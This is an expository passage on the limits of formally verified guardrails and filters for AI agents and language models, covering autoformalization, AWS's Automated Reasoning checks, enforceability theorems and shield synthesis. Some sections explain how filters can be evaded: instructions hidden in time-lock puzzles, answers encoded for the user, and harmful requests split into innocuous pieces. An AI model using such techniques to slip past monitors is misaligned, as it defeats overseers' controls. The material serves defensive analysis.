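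In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett use a language model to translate a statement into logic, back into English, and then into logic again. A formal tool compares the two formulas. If they differ, the system works out which step introduced the error and tries to repair it. The researchers tested the method on two Texas statutory codes, one on transport and one on parks and wildlife. An ambiguity can survive any such round trip. If the model translates its first formula back into the ambiguous sentence "refunds above $50 require approval", it may well produce the same formula again.

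*MANTRA* applies the comparison to procedural manuals to produce tests for agents. A language model uses a passage of a manual to write a list of checks that an agent's trace must pass. Separately, it writes a model of the manual, which describes when each tool is permitted and what the tool changes. The solver then searches for a trace of at most 16 tool calls that passes every check but uses a tool when the model of the manual forbids it. For example, if a manual forbids ordering a monitor that is already in stock and the checks omit this rule, the solver can return a trace in which the agent orders one anyway. A second search looks for traces that the model of the manual permits but exactly one check rejects, because that check may be too strict. After each search, a language-model judge decides what to repair.

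Of 703 test cases, 297 remained after both searches. The researchers read them all and removed 12, mostly for technical faults such as requiring an exact string, which left 285, or 41%. The share was 71% for a 1,313-word airline policy and 26% for a 16,644-word cabin-safety manual. The researchers did not review the rejected cases, some of which may have been correct, so these percentages are not accuracy rates.

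They found no surviving case in which the checks and the model contained the same mistake. This is encouraging because GPT-5.4 wrote both, and the solver cannot detect a mistake that appears in both. The finding would be more convincing if people outside the project had done the reading.

### Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a translation system called Automated Reasoning checks. A customer uploads a policy, and a language model translates it into variables and rules for a solver. When a chatbot later answers a question, three language models each translate the exchange into premises and a conclusion. In the answer "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park", the premise is that the visitor has at least $50, and the conclusion is that they can enter the park. The service approves the answer only if the rules and the premises together imply the conclusion.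 By default, all three translations must also agree.

An and colleagues illustrate this with a park that charges seniors a reduced fee. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough in the low season, and a chatbot says no. The visit would cost $35.75 without credits, but buying some of the park's discounted credits lowers the cost to $35.34. The solver found that the chatbot's answer did not follow from the rules, while two Claude models accepted the answer.

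The translated policy is the filter's rule layer, and the three models that translate the chatbot's answer are its labeller. Comparing the models' translations guards against misreading the answer, but it doesn't catch mistakes in the translation of the policy, so the customer has to rely on tests and review for those.

The solver can generate the tests. It produces a situation and the outcome the rules imply, and a person says whether that outcome is right. This works well for finding errors in conditions that the formulas mention, but less well for finding missing conditions. For example, formula B has no variable for the order, so no case generated from it will specify whether two $40 refunds belong to the same order.

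For review, the service displays each rule in logic and in "if … then" English. It fills in the English from templates, which avoids a second round of language-model errors. Customers can also compare the rules with the original text, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026), and AWS's documentation describes a "fidelity report" with scores for coverage and accuracy. Reviewing a long policy is still a lot of work. An and colleagues ran the translator on a 274-page document and got 1,467 rules, which would take about 49 hours to read once at two minutes a rule.

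AWS makes strong claims for the result. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" and "provable assurance". These are a vendor's claims, and the tests by An and colleagues, nearly all of whom work at AWS, give a less flattering picture. They used 563 correct and incorrect answers to questions about policy documents, ran each three times, and left the translated policies unreviewed. The table gives the results as miss rates (incorrect answers approved) and false-block rates (correct answers not approved):

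| Method | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 4.8% | 72.0% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, three must agree | 1.8% | 85.1% |
| One language-model judge with extended thinking | 8.8% | 45.0% |
| Three language-model judges, all must agree | 5.4% | 67.6% |

Requiring agreement cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but it also cut correct ones from 317 to 169. About one approval in 18 was still wrong. Overall, 42.4% of verdicts were correct.

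The service's only result near 99% was its 99.4% on what the researchers call soundness, the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals. The researchers acknowledge that a filter that blocks everything would score well on this measure. The same is true of soundness in the usual sense, but that standard is much stricter because it allows no wrong approvals.

An and colleagues defend the trade-off by arguing that a wrong approval does more harm than a delay, and that a chatbot can revise an answer the service has not approved. In a test with policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%, though the service itself judged that improvement. Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average.

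Human review of the policy seems to help more than extra translations, because it can reduce both kinds of error. After several person-hours of work on the Ryanair policy, the service approved 20 of 44 correct answers, up from 11, and none of 18 incorrect ones, down from two. The test was small, and the reviewers had access to about two-thirds of its questions. A filter that approved one incorrect answer in ten would still have a 15% chance of rejecting all 18.

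### The formula and the policy that was meant

Even if an engineer correctly proves that a filter enforces formula A, the agent can still pay a $90 refund that nobody approved, because formula A permits it. Dantas and colleagues call it false assurance when a verifier finds no violations of the formula and people take that to mean there are no violations of the policy.

A solver can prove that two formulas are equivalent, but even a stronger proof method cannot prove that either one matches what the company meant, because that intention is not written in logic. A person still has to judge whether they match. *MANTRA* therefore does not claim to certify compliance with the original manual.

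Software verification has the same difficulty. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) describes a method in which language models translate a program and its intended behaviour into a verifier's language. The verifier checks every step of the proof, so a bad suggestion from a model cannot produce a false theorem. But nobody has formally verified all of the translations, so the paper calls its method "formal program reasoning" instead of end-to-end verification. Users still have to check whether the translations misrepresent the program or its purpose.

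## Which rules can a filter enforce exactly?

Some rules can't be enforced by any filter without mistakes, even if the formula captures what the company meant and the labeller reports every fact correctly. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) call a filter exact if it blocks every forbidden item (soundness) and passes every permitted one (transparency). Whether an exact filter exists depends on when a violation becomes visible, whether a program can compute the verdict, and what the filter can observe.

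### Safety and liveness properties

A safety property is a rule for which every violation shows up after finitely many steps and cannot be repaired by any later step. Formally, a rule P is the set of infinite traces it permits, and a bad prefix is a finite sequence of steps that cannot be extended to any trace in P. P is a safety property if every infinite trace outside P has a bad prefix. The revocation rule is a safety property because any trace that breaks it contains a "revoke" and a later "send", and nothing that happens afterwards changes that. The cap rule is also a safety property. With a cap of $1,000, paying the plumber $700 and then $400 on the same day is a bad prefix.

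A rule P is a liveness property if every finite trace has at least one continuation that satisfies P. "Every payment is followed by a confirmation" is a liveness property, because a confirmation can still follow any payment. It has no bad prefixes, so a run-time monitor never reaches a final verdict on it.

Some rules, such as "send nothing after revocation, and confirm every payment", are neither safety properties nor liveness properties. Alpern and Schneider proved in the 1980s that every set of infinite traces is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. In principle, an engineer can therefore split any such rule in two and look for a filter that enforces the safety part.

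### Monitors that halt and monitors that edit

Schneider's monitors can intervene only by halting the program, and he proved that they can enforce only safety properties. A monitor must decide whether to halt based on the events so far. If it halts the program after some sequence of events, it rules out every trace that begins with that sequence, so every trace it rejects has a bad prefix.

A monitor cannot enforce every safety property exactly, because it must be able to work out whether the next step would complete a bad prefix. The rule "never print the code of a program that would run for ever" is a safety property, since each violation is a single event. But no monitor can enforce it exactly, because Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it ever stops (the halting problem). Building on earlier work in software security, Amer and colleagues state that,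 in general, an exact monitor exists if and only if an algorithm can decide which finite traces are forbidden.

Ligatti and colleagues defined more powerful monitors, called edit automata, that can suppress an action and insert it again later. An edit automaton can enforce the payment rule even though the rule isn't a safety property. It holds back each payment the program attempts. If a confirmation follows, the automaton releases the payment and then the confirmation, so a program that obeys the rule still performs all its actions in the original order. If no confirmation comes, the payment never happens, so the resulting trace contains no unconfirmed payment.

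This only works if the program can continue without the result of the action the automaton is holding. An agent often can't, since its next step depends on what the tool returns. If the "confirmation" is the bank's receipt, it cannot arrive until the payment goes through, so the automaton would hold the payment forever.

### Filters that act before a tool call

Ray studies filters that must respond to each proposed tool call at once, and whose allowed actions cannot be undone. He proves that an exact filter exists for a rule, provided the rule permits at least one trace, if and only if two conditions hold:

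- The rule is a safety property.
- The filter's class of automaton can recognise the rule's permitted prefixes, meaning the finite traces that are not yet violations.

We can prove that these conditions are sufficient by constructing a filter that runs the automaton alongside the agent and blocks any action that would complete a bad prefix. The filter is sound because every trace that violates a safety property contains a bad prefix, and transparent because compliant traces contain none.

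To see why the rule must be a safety property, suppose it isn't. Then some forbidden infinite trace has no bad prefix, so each of its finite prefixes also begins some permitted trace. Suppose the agent proposes the actions of this forbidden trace one at a time. At each step, the actions so far could also begin a permitted trace, so transparency requires the filter to allow the next one. The filter therefore allows the whole forbidden trace, which makes it unsound.

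In the payment example, the forbidden trace is "pay" followed by nothing. A transparent filter has to allow "pay", because the agent might be about to confirm it. After the payment, the filter cannot force a confirmation. Choosing at random doesn't help, since a transparent filter must allow each of these actions with probability 1. Substituting another action doesn't help either, because that changes what a compliant agent does.

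Ray's formal definition of soundness is slightly too weak for this argument. It requires only that the executed trace contain no bad prefix. The payment rule has no bad prefixes, so a filter that allowed everything would count as exact. The proof works if soundness means that the whole executed trace obeys the rule, which is how Ray treats it in the payment example.

Whether an automaton can enforce a rule depends on its memory. For example, a finite automaton cannot enforce the cap rule for an open-ended list of recipients, but an automaton with counters can. If the filter can be any program, the rule must allow an algorithm to decide whether any given finite trace is a permitted prefix.

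The theorem also assumes that blocking an action is never itself a violation, which fails for deadlines. "Every payment is confirmed within 24 hours" is a safety property, but a filter cannot block the passing of time. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026), a study of when AI systems may rely on the messages they receive, avoids this problem by restricting only the actions that the system controls. The shortest violating trace then always ends in a step that the filter can refuse. An engineer can sometimes rewrite a rule in this form. For example, "No payment goes out until the user has confirmed it" differs from the original rule, but a filter can enforce it exactly.

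### Rules about what text means or does

For some propositions about text, no labeller can always be correct. Amer and colleagues treat a language model as a procedure that takes a prompt and a random seed and returns a string. A policy is a set of forbidden strings, and a filter is a program that reads the prompt and the output and either blocks or passes the output. They assume the model can emit any finite string, given a suitable prompt and seed. Under that assumption, an exact filter exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can determine whether any given string is forbidden.

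One direction is immediate, because a filter can run that algorithm. For the other, suppose that an exact filter exists. It only has to be right about outputs that the model can give to the prompt in question. So to decide whether a string is forbidden, an algorithm first goes through pairs of prompts and seeds until it finds one for which the model outputs that string. This search always ends, because the model can emit every string. The algorithm then gives the filter the string and the prompt it found. The filter's verdict on them must be correct, so the algorithm decides the policy.

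Every filter for an undecidable policy therefore gives the wrong verdict on infinitely many strings. If it made only finitely many mistakes, a programmer could store the corrections in a table, and the corrected filter would decide an undecidable policy. A sound filter's mistakes are all permitted strings that it blocks, and a transparent filter's are all forbidden strings that it passes. This is true however good the classifier is, even if the filter is itself a language model.

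The result matters only for undecidable policies. A ban on a list of phrases, or on any pattern that a finite automaton can recognise, is decidable. A ban on false statements of arithmetic is undecidable, but it becomes decidable if the statements use addition but not multiplication. A ban on programs that would ever perform a harmful action is also undecidable.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) shows why with an example based on Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes and has been neither proved nor refuted. Suppose a program checks the even numbers one by one and opens a safe if it finds a counterexample. The program is harmless if and only if the conjecture is true, so a filter that judged it correctly from its code would settle the conjecture. The search can be replaced with any other program. "Run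 this program, then open the safe" is harmful exactly when the program stops, so a filter that could judge all such combinations would solve the halting problem.

The theorem applies to a policy only once somebody has defined exactly which strings it forbids. Nobody has done so for "contains personal data", so the theorem doesn't show that this policy is undecidable. The phrase is vague, which is a different problem. Amer and colleagues prove that a ban on messages that lead a recipient to do harm is undecidable if the recipient carries out any encoded program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. No person does this, and Amer and colleagues note that the result "is not a theorem about persuasion".

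Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues made an earlier version of the argument in *Fundamental Limitations of LLM Censorship Necessitate New Approaches* (2024). They apply Rice's theorem, a generalisation of the halting problem, under which every non-trivial question about what a program computes is undecidable. They conclude that, because language models write programs, no algorithm can determine which outputs are permissible. This proves one direction of the later theorem for one kind of policy. Amer and colleagues add the converse, that a decidable policy always has an exact filter, and the point about infinitely many errors.

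Glukhov and colleagues also give an argument that doesn't depend on programs or unlimited length. A user could ask the model to answer in a code that only the user can read. If a text is forbidden, they argue, an encoded version is equally forbidden for anyone who can decode it. For any forbidden text and any harmless text of limited length, some code turns the forbidden text into the harmless one. A filter that doesn't know which codes the user knows therefore can't confirm that any text is harmless, so it must forbid everything or nothing.

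This argument seems too strong. For "good morning" to stand for a recipe for a nerve agent, the user needs a code book that pairs the two, so the user already has the recipe. The argument is more worrying for ordinary ciphers, where the key is short and the content comes from the model. But ciphertext usually looks like gibberish, so a filter could block unreadable text. That would also block some harmless text, so the filter would be sound but not transparent.

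Pérez-Acle asks a slightly different question. A gatekeeper has to judge programs from their code, using one rulebook that lists what is allowed and another that lists what is not. Each verdict needs evidence that a machine can check in finite time. His theorem covers three requirements:

| Requirement on the program | Finite evidence for every violation? | Finite evidence for every compliant program? |
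|---|---|---|
| It never performs a forbidden action | yes | no |
| It publishes the same output whatever the value of a secret | no | no |
| It eventually answers every request | no | no |

The first row is asymmetric because running a program until it opens the safe proves that it can, but no amount of running proves that it never will. Leaks of secrets are harder to prove. If the program publishes different values for different secrets, a finite record shows the leak. But if one output is just shorter than the other, no finite record can show whether the program has finished or is still working.

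A longer rulebook helps, but it is never complete. Pérez-Acle shows that any sound rulebook of *n* bits leaves out some compliant program only about *n* bits long.

### Filters that would take too long

Even if a policy is decidable, checking it may take too long for a filter to enforce it. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) use cryptography to show that this can happen in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. One of their tools is the time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but takes a long time to solve, even with extra computers. An attacker hides harmful instructions in such a puzzle and disguises it as an ordinary prompt. A model with enough computing time solves the puzzle and follows the instructions. A filter with much less computing time than the model cannot tell the prompt from a harmless one.

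Giving the filter as much computing time as the model would defeat this attack. Ball and colleagues reply that nobody would then need the untrusted model, since the filter could do the model's work. They also prove that for any language model, there is a second model whose outputs are harmful by some standard but cannot be distinguished from the first model's by any efficient filter. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model.

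These theorems rest on cryptographic assumptions that are widely believed but unproven. More importantly, they show that every efficient filter fails on some models, but not that this is true of any model in use. Ball and colleagues accept that the models they construct may be contrived, and their result about outputs also uses a constructed standard of harm. They reply that contrived security weaknesses often become real ones, citing a flaw in Ethereum contracts that seemed only theoretical until thieves used it in 2016 to steal over $60 million. That is a fair reason not to call a text filter secure just because nobody has beaten it yet. It is weaker support for their broader conclusion that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, since a filter may not need to understand the prompt. For example, the cap rule blocks a $5,000 transfer even if a hidden instruction caused the assistant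 to propose it.

### Situations that look the same

A filter with unlimited computing power can still fail for lack of information. Alglave and Cousot work through the case of an assistant that helps a user named Oma to renew her passport. The assistant checks her draft application, finds it complete, and proposes to mark it as ready. In one possible situation, the draft hasn't changed since the check. In another, Oma has edited it and nothing recorded the edit. The filter should allow the proposal only in the first situation:

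| Situation | Report from the readiness service | Report from a service that watches for edits | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft unchanged | nothing new | nothing new | allow |
| Draft edited | nothing new | edit detected | block |

A filter that receives only the readiness service's report gets the same information in both situations, so it has to give the same verdict. Alglave and Cousot prove that an exact filter exists if and only if no two possible situations produce the same observations but need different verdicts. Further analysis of the old record will not reveal Oma's edit, but connecting the service that watches for edits solves the problem.

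Without that service, the best sound policy is to allow an action only if it would be acceptable in every situation that fits the observations. Alglave and Cousot prove that no sound filter allows more. This can be very restrictive. Suppose a company runs two copies of the payment assistant, each with its own running total. Each total leaves out the other copy's payments, and the other copy may already have paid the plumber $1,000 today, so a sound filter on either one would have to block every payment to the plumber. The engineer can fix this by giving both copies a shared total, but not by improving the filter.

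The missing observation is obvious in that example. In general, finding the smallest set of services that can distinguish every two situations needing different verdicts is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case.

A filter often can't observe the user's intentions either. Glukhov and colleagues point out that a user could ask for the components of ransomware in separate conversations, each of which looks harmless. A request for a function that encrypts files looks the same whether the user is writing ransomware or a backup tool. If the policy forbids one and permits the other, no filter that sees only the request can enforce it exactly.

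### What the limits leave possible

Every deployed language model stops at some maximum length, so it has only finitely many possible outputs. Any finite set is decidable, because a program can store it as a list, so the theorem about undecidable policies doesn't apply. Amer and colleagues acknowledge this, as do Glukhov and colleagues for Rice's theorem. Finiteness guarantees that an exact filter exists, but not that anyone can build it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words and word fragments), there are 10^5,000 possible outputs of 1,000 tokens, far too many to list. Amer and colleagues also prove that, for an undecidable policy, no single algorithm can produce the correct filter for every length limit.

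Vassilev (2025) claims in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that for any policy there are harmful prompts that evade it. This result would be stronger and would still hold for finite inputs, but the proof does not support it. The proof adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some truths unproved. In Vassilev's argument, the unprovable truth is that every program that outputs a certain prompt is longer than a certain number of bits. A filter can block a prompt without proving anything about program length, and a filter that blocks every prompt is a counterexample to the claim.

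The theorems also put no lower limit on how often a filter makes mistakes in practice. A filter can be wrong about infinitely many strings and still rarely make a mistake, if the model almost never produces those strings. Amer and colleagues show that for any policy, any pattern of use and any error rate above zero, some sound filter blocks permitted outputs less often than that rate. To keep wrongful blocks below one output in a thousand, for example, the filter can use a finite list of strings that accounts for more than 99.9% of what the model produces. It passes the permitted strings on the list and blocks everything else. Somebody still has to label the list correctly, and for an undecidable policy no algorithm can do that for every possible list.

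Pérez-Acle's simulations support the same conclusion. In 2.2 million randomly generated programs, the theoretical obstacle was not typical, and it arose mainly with programs designed to cause it. This is reassuring about accidents but not about attacks, because attackers choose the unusual cases on purpose. Suppose one use in 1,000 is an attack, half of attacks get a forbidden output past the filter, and each success costs $10,000. The expected loss from attacks is then $5 per use, even if the filter makes almost no mistakes on ordinary traffic.

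A company can also require less than exact enforcement. Pérez-Acle suggests specifying which programs the gatekeeper must admit and which it must refuse, and allowing either decision on the rest. For example, the gatekeeper might have to admit any program built from a set of approved templates and refuse any program that opens the safe. If no program built from the templates opens the safe, a gatekeeper that admits only those programs meets both requirements. It also refuses many harmless programs, which the specification allows.

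At least for agents, it is most useful to intercept actions instead of judging text. No filter can determine from the code of every program whether it will open the safe, but a monitor can let the program run and stop it if it tries. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can exactly enforce any rule that forbids a specified set of actions, provided that it observes every action and can stop each one. The program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture can therefore run indefinitely, because the monitor would stop any attempt to open the safe.

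Interception works less well when the harm lies in what an action delivers. A monitor can stop any email before it leaves, but enforcing the privacy rule still requires judging whether the body contains personal data. Amer and colleagues prove that no monitor can exactly enforce an undecidable policy on the delivered text. The cap and revocation rules avoid this problem because they depend only on amounts, recipients, dates and the order of events.

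## How can a filter be proved to follow its rules?

Once an engineer knows that an exact filter for a rule exists, they can get a proven one in two ways. A program can compute the filter from the specification, which makes it correct by construction, or the engineer can write the rules by hand and have a solver search them for mistakes. Researchers have computed filters mostly for robots and vehicles, while the rules around chatbots and agents are usually handwritten.

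### Shield synthesis as a game

The payment assistant's filter can wait until the last moment to block a transfer, because a blocked transfer changes nothing. A robot may keep moving even when its filter blocks an action, so the filter has to plan ahead. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before it reaches the edge.

Suppose a robot is driving towards a wall. There are d empty cells in front of it, and its speed is v cells per step. At each step it either holds its speed or brakes, which lowers v by 1, and then it moves v cells. It crashes if v is greater than the number of empty cells left.

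At d = 2 and v = 2, holding speed takes the robot to d = 0 with v = 2. The robot has not crashed yet, but it can no longer avoid crashing, because even if it brakes it still has to move one more cell. A shield therefore has to forbid holding speed at d = 2 and v = 2, while a filter that only checked whether the next move causes a crash would allow it.

The algorithm that computes the shield starts with every state that does not violate the rule. It then deletes each state from which no action is sure to lead to a state still in the set, and repeats this until there is nothing left to delete. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, define the states that survive a round as:

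CPre(S) = { x : f(x, u) ⊆ S for some action u }

Here S is the current set, and f(x, u) is the set of all states that can follow state x after action u. If the robot's top speed is 3, the loop runs as follows:

| Speed | States at the start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | d ≥ 0 | d ≥ 0 | d ≥ 0 |
| 2 | d ≥ 0 | d ≥ 1 | d ≥ 1 |
| 3 | d ≥ 0 | d ≥ 2 | d ≥ 3 |

Round 1 deletes the states from which the robot crashes on its next move whatever it does, including d = 0, v = 2. Round 2 deletes d = 2, v = 3, because braking there leads to d = 0, v = 2, which round 1 deleted. A third round would delete nothing, so the loop stops.

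The remaining states are called the winning region because the algorithm treats the problem as a game between the filter and the environment. So far the environment has had no moves, but it gains one if the floor is slippery and the robot may slide one extra cell on any step in which it moves. The minimum distance then rises from 1 to 2 at speed 2, and from 3 to 5 at speed 3. At d = 1, v = 2 the robot might stop in time, but the algorithm deletes the state because the robot might also slide.

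At run time, the shield allows exactly those actions that are sure to keep the robot in the winning region. On the dry floor, it allows only braking at d = 2, v = 2 and either action at d = 3, v = 2. Every state in the region has at least one allowed action, because the loop deleted every state without one. A robot that starts in the region therefore never crashes and never runs out of allowed actions.

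The shield also blocks no more than it has to, given the model. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that whenever their shield blocks an action, at least one environment fits the model and everything observed so far, and in that environment allowing the action would create a risk of violation that no later choice could remove. The real environment may be different. If the engineer models a slippery floor and the real floor is dry, the shield will make the robot brake earlier than necessary.

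Blocking is always available and never violates the payment assistant's three rules, so the loop deletes nothing and a simple monitor is enough.

### The early experiments

To handle rules about the order of events, Alshiekh and colleagues pair each state of the environment model with a state of the rule's automaton and play the game on the pairs. One of their examples is a 100-litre water tank. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while a valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and after each change the valve must keep its new setting for at least three seconds. Solving the resulting 602-state game automatically produces a shield that prevents the valve from being opened when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres.

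The 2017 experiments tested shields around controllers that learned by trial and error in four simulated settings: the water tank, robots on small grids, a car driving around a block, and the Atari submarine game Seaquest. The reported times to compute a shield were all two seconds or less. The shielded controllers broke no rules, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of its training. Shielding did not change the score in Seaquest, and it made learning faster in most of the other tests.

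These conditions were easy for a shield because the model of the grids was exact and, in Seaquest, the shield read the submarine's depth and oxygen directly from the simulator, while the controller had only the image on the screen. Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their approach is that it needs a model, but argue that this is unavoidable when whether an action is safe depends on the state of the environment.

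A shield has to stay active after training. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) trained controllers to play a two-player version of Snake, some with shields and some without. In most of their experiments, shielded training produced less safe final policies than unshielded training. A controller learns little about avoiding an unsafe action if it never experiences the consequences. But adding penalties for blocked actions did not solve the problem.

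Computing a shield in advance also becomes impractical for large environments, because the work grows exponentially with the number of variables in the model. Könighofer and colleagues instead compute their shield while the system runs. For each available action, the shield calculates the probability of a violation within the next k steps, assuming the system makes the safest possible choices afterwards. It blocks the action if this probability is too far above that of the safest alternative. This requires a model that includes the probabilities of different outcomes.

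The guarantee is also weaker, because a violation may become unavoidable more than k steps before it happens. For example, at d = 2, v = 2, the shield would let the robot hold its speed with k = 1 but not with k = 2. The calculation's running time also has no upper limit, so the method suits only systems that can safely wait for an answer.

### Changing rules and verified controllers

An ordinary shield enforces one fixed specification, but the specification for a robot in an unfamiliar building changes each time the robot discovers an obstacle. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues divide the area the robot can see into cells, any of which may contain an obstacle. Even their coarsest grid has 400 cells, which gives 2⁴⁰⁰ possible layouts, too many to prepare a shield for each.

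Their method prepares one shield per cell, for an obstacle in that cell alone. At run time, it keeps only the actions that the shields for all obstacles in view allow. This can leave the robot with no action, for example if one shield allows only a left turn and another only a right turn. The method therefore runs the deletion loop again, starting from the actions that remain. Starting there loses no safe option, because any controller that avoids all the obstacles must use actions that all the shields allow.

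Preparing the shields took about 3 to 19 minutes on a personal computer. Updating them took a fraction of a second to a few seconds per step, up to five times faster than recomputing them from scratch. That may still be too slow, since the modelled robot takes a step every 0.1 seconds. In simulation, the robot never collided with anything, but it sometimes got stuck.

The proof assumes that the engineer knows the robot's equations of motion and an upper limit on any disturbance, and that obstacles never move. The shield treats everything outside the robot's view as a wall, since there may be unseen obstacles there. If a new shield does not cover the robot's current position, the old one stays in use until a later one does.

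Checking every action can also be slow. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* for neural networks that steer an agent around a simple simulated world. The five best networks, out of more than 250, reached the target in 91% to 97% of runs and had no collisions in 100 trials. A verifier, which searches all possible inputs for one that produces a forbidden output, still found such an input for every network. If a network had a 0.33% chance of a collision in each trial, it would complete 100 trials without one about 72% of the time.

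A shield prevented all collisions but made the system 31 to 40 times slower, even though it overrode only 5% to 11% of actions. Turning the shield off wherever the network was proved safe without it reduced the slowdown to between 13 and 22 times. To find where this was possible, a sampling program first identified regions of the input space that looked safe, and a verifier then tried to prove that they were. This analysis took roughly two hours per network.

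On a more realistic robot-navigation task, the slowdown fell from about 4.5 times to between 1.5 and 3.6 times. But the researchers skipped the verifier there to save time and relied on sampling, so the guarantee is only probabilistic. The method needs a model of the environment and a network small enough to verify, and Corsi and colleagues say it is unclear how anyone would verify a large language model.

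### Filters that learn when to intervene

All of these shields need a model whose states are quantities like distances and speeds. Such a model is much harder to write for an agent that shops online, where the state includes web pages and the user's finances. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) uses control theory to define the ideal filter for such an agent, then trains a language model to approximate it.

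They first define a margin ℓ(s), which measures how far state s is from failure and is negative once failure has occurred. For a shopping assistant that must leave the user enough to live on, the margin could be the bank balance minus the monthly cost of living. The safety value of a state s₀ is then:

V(s₀) = max over policies of ( min over t ≥ 0 of ℓ(sₜ) )

This is the smallest margin that will occur if the agent does everything it can to avoid failure. If this margin is negative, the agent cannot avoid failure.

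For the robot on the dry floor, let the margin be d, which is negative if the robot overshoots. At d = 0, v = 2, even full braking carries the robot one cell too far, so V = −1. At d = 2, v = 2, holding speed leads to that state and so has a value of −1, while braking has a value of 1. The filter replaces any action whose value is not positive with the highest-valued action. With exact values, this would be essentially the same shield that the deletion loop produces.

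Pandya and colleagues cannot calculate exact values for situations described in text, so their language model learns to estimate them by trial and error in a simulator. They also train it on a modified equation that gives less weight to the distant future, because standard learning methods may not converge with the original one. Because of these approximations, the theory describes the ideal filter but doesn't prove anything about the trained one.

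The filter was tested in simulated driving, online shopping and driver assistance. It identified unsafe actions more accurately than guardrails trained on text labels, without making the agents worse at their tasks. The same filter can be wrapped around different models without access to their weights. It also proposes a safe alternative to an unsafe action. Most guardrails for language models only refuse, and refusing to steer a car that is speeding towards an obstacle can cause a crash.

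This improves on blocking, but the filter's guarantees are similar to those of a trained classifier. The filter still depends on a simulator to model the environment, and an error in the simulator would be hard to notice in the finished filter. It also works only if the text contains enough information to work out the true state of the world.

### Checking handwritten rules

Most rules for chatbots and agents come from people, or from language models that translate what people wrote, and a set of rules can contain mistakes that are not visible in any single one. A solver can find some of these. Suppose a developer writes four rules for the payment assistant, where a is the amount in whole dollars, A means that the recipient is approved, C means that the user has confirmed the transfer, and B means that the filter blocks it:

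1. Block transfers above $1,000: a > 1000 → B
2. Block transfers above $2,000 to unapproved recipients: a > 2000 ∧ ¬A → B
3. Allow transfers that the user has confirmed: C → ¬B
4. Allow transfers of $0, which test whether an account exists: a = 0 → ¬B

The payment tool accepts only amounts from $1 to $5,000, so the developer adds 1 ≤ a ≤ 5000 to every question:

| Check | Formula for the solver, with 1 ≤ a ≤ 5000 | Result |
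|---|---|---|
| Can rule 4 ever fire? | a = 0 | no solution, so it never fires |
| Is rule 2 redundant? | a > 2000 ∧ ¬A ∧ ¬(a > 1000) | no solution, so rule 1 already covers every case |
| Do rules 1 and 3 conflict? | a > 1000 ∧ C | they conflict, for example at a = 1001 with C true |
| Are the four rules consistent? | all four rules joined by "and" | consistent, for example at a = 50 with A true, B and C false |

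The last two results are compatible because logical consistency requires only that at least one case satisfies all the rules, and an unconfirmed $50 transfer does. Rules can still conflict in other cases, with one requiring the filter to block and another requiring it to allow. A developer who checked only for consistency would miss the conflict over the confirmed transfer of $1,001. If blocking takes priority over allowing, as in Cedar, the filter will block that transfer, but the developer should still ask whether the company wants this.

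The unconfirmed $50 transfer also reveals a gap, since none of the four rules applies to it. The developer has to choose a default.

A rule that never fires can be a sign of a dangerous mistake. Suppose the developer thinks the tool takes amounts in cents and writes rule 1 as a > 100000, intending a cap of $1,000. The tool takes amounts in dollars and never accepts more than 5,000, so the rule blocks nothing.

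### Can a rule about the past ever fire?

For a rule over traces, the same question is whether any sequence of events can take the rule's automaton to its "violated" state. A finite automaton has finitely many states, so a program can explore them all. For the revocation rule, the program would quickly find the sequence "revoke, send". But an automaton with counters can have infinitely many combinations of state and counter values, so the search might never end.

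The undecidability of two-counter machines carries over to rule sets whose counters can go down as well as up. Ray shows this by turning any two-counter machine program into a rule. At each "tick" event, the rule's automaton carries out the program's next instruction, and it enters its "violated" state if the program stops. Such a rule is still easy to enforce, because the filter only has to carry out one instruction per tick and block the tick that would cause a violation.

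Ray also identifies a more limited language in which an algorithm can always answer the question. Counters in this language can only go up. A condition can compare a counter, or a counter plus the proposed amount, with a fixed number, but never with another counter. A rule that applies to each recipient can use only the data of the recipient named in the current action, and no condition can combine data from separate rules. The language can express the cap and revocation rules, "authenticate before access", and limits on how often an agent can do something. Daily totals never need resetting, because each recipient has a separate counter for each date.

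Two simplifications make the search finite. Under a cap of $1,000, a total that has passed the cap never comes back down, so the algorithm can treat all such totals as one value. That leaves 1,002 values, from 0 to 1,000 plus "over". Recipients also do not affect one another. If a sequence of events breaks the cap for the plumber, it still does so after every event about other recipients is removed. The algorithm therefore has to consider only one recipient, however many the assistant pays.

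The problem is in PSPACE, so the memory required grows only polynomially with the length of the rules. The time can grow exponentially, partly because adding one digit to a cap multiplies the number of possible totals by about ten.

The ban on comparing two counters excludes rules such as "refunds never outnumber sales". Ray needs this ban because two counters that only go up can imitate one that goes up and down. The imitated value is the difference between them, so checking whether they are equal checks whether that value is zero. Two such pairs would recreate the undecidable case.

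### Assumptions behind a proof

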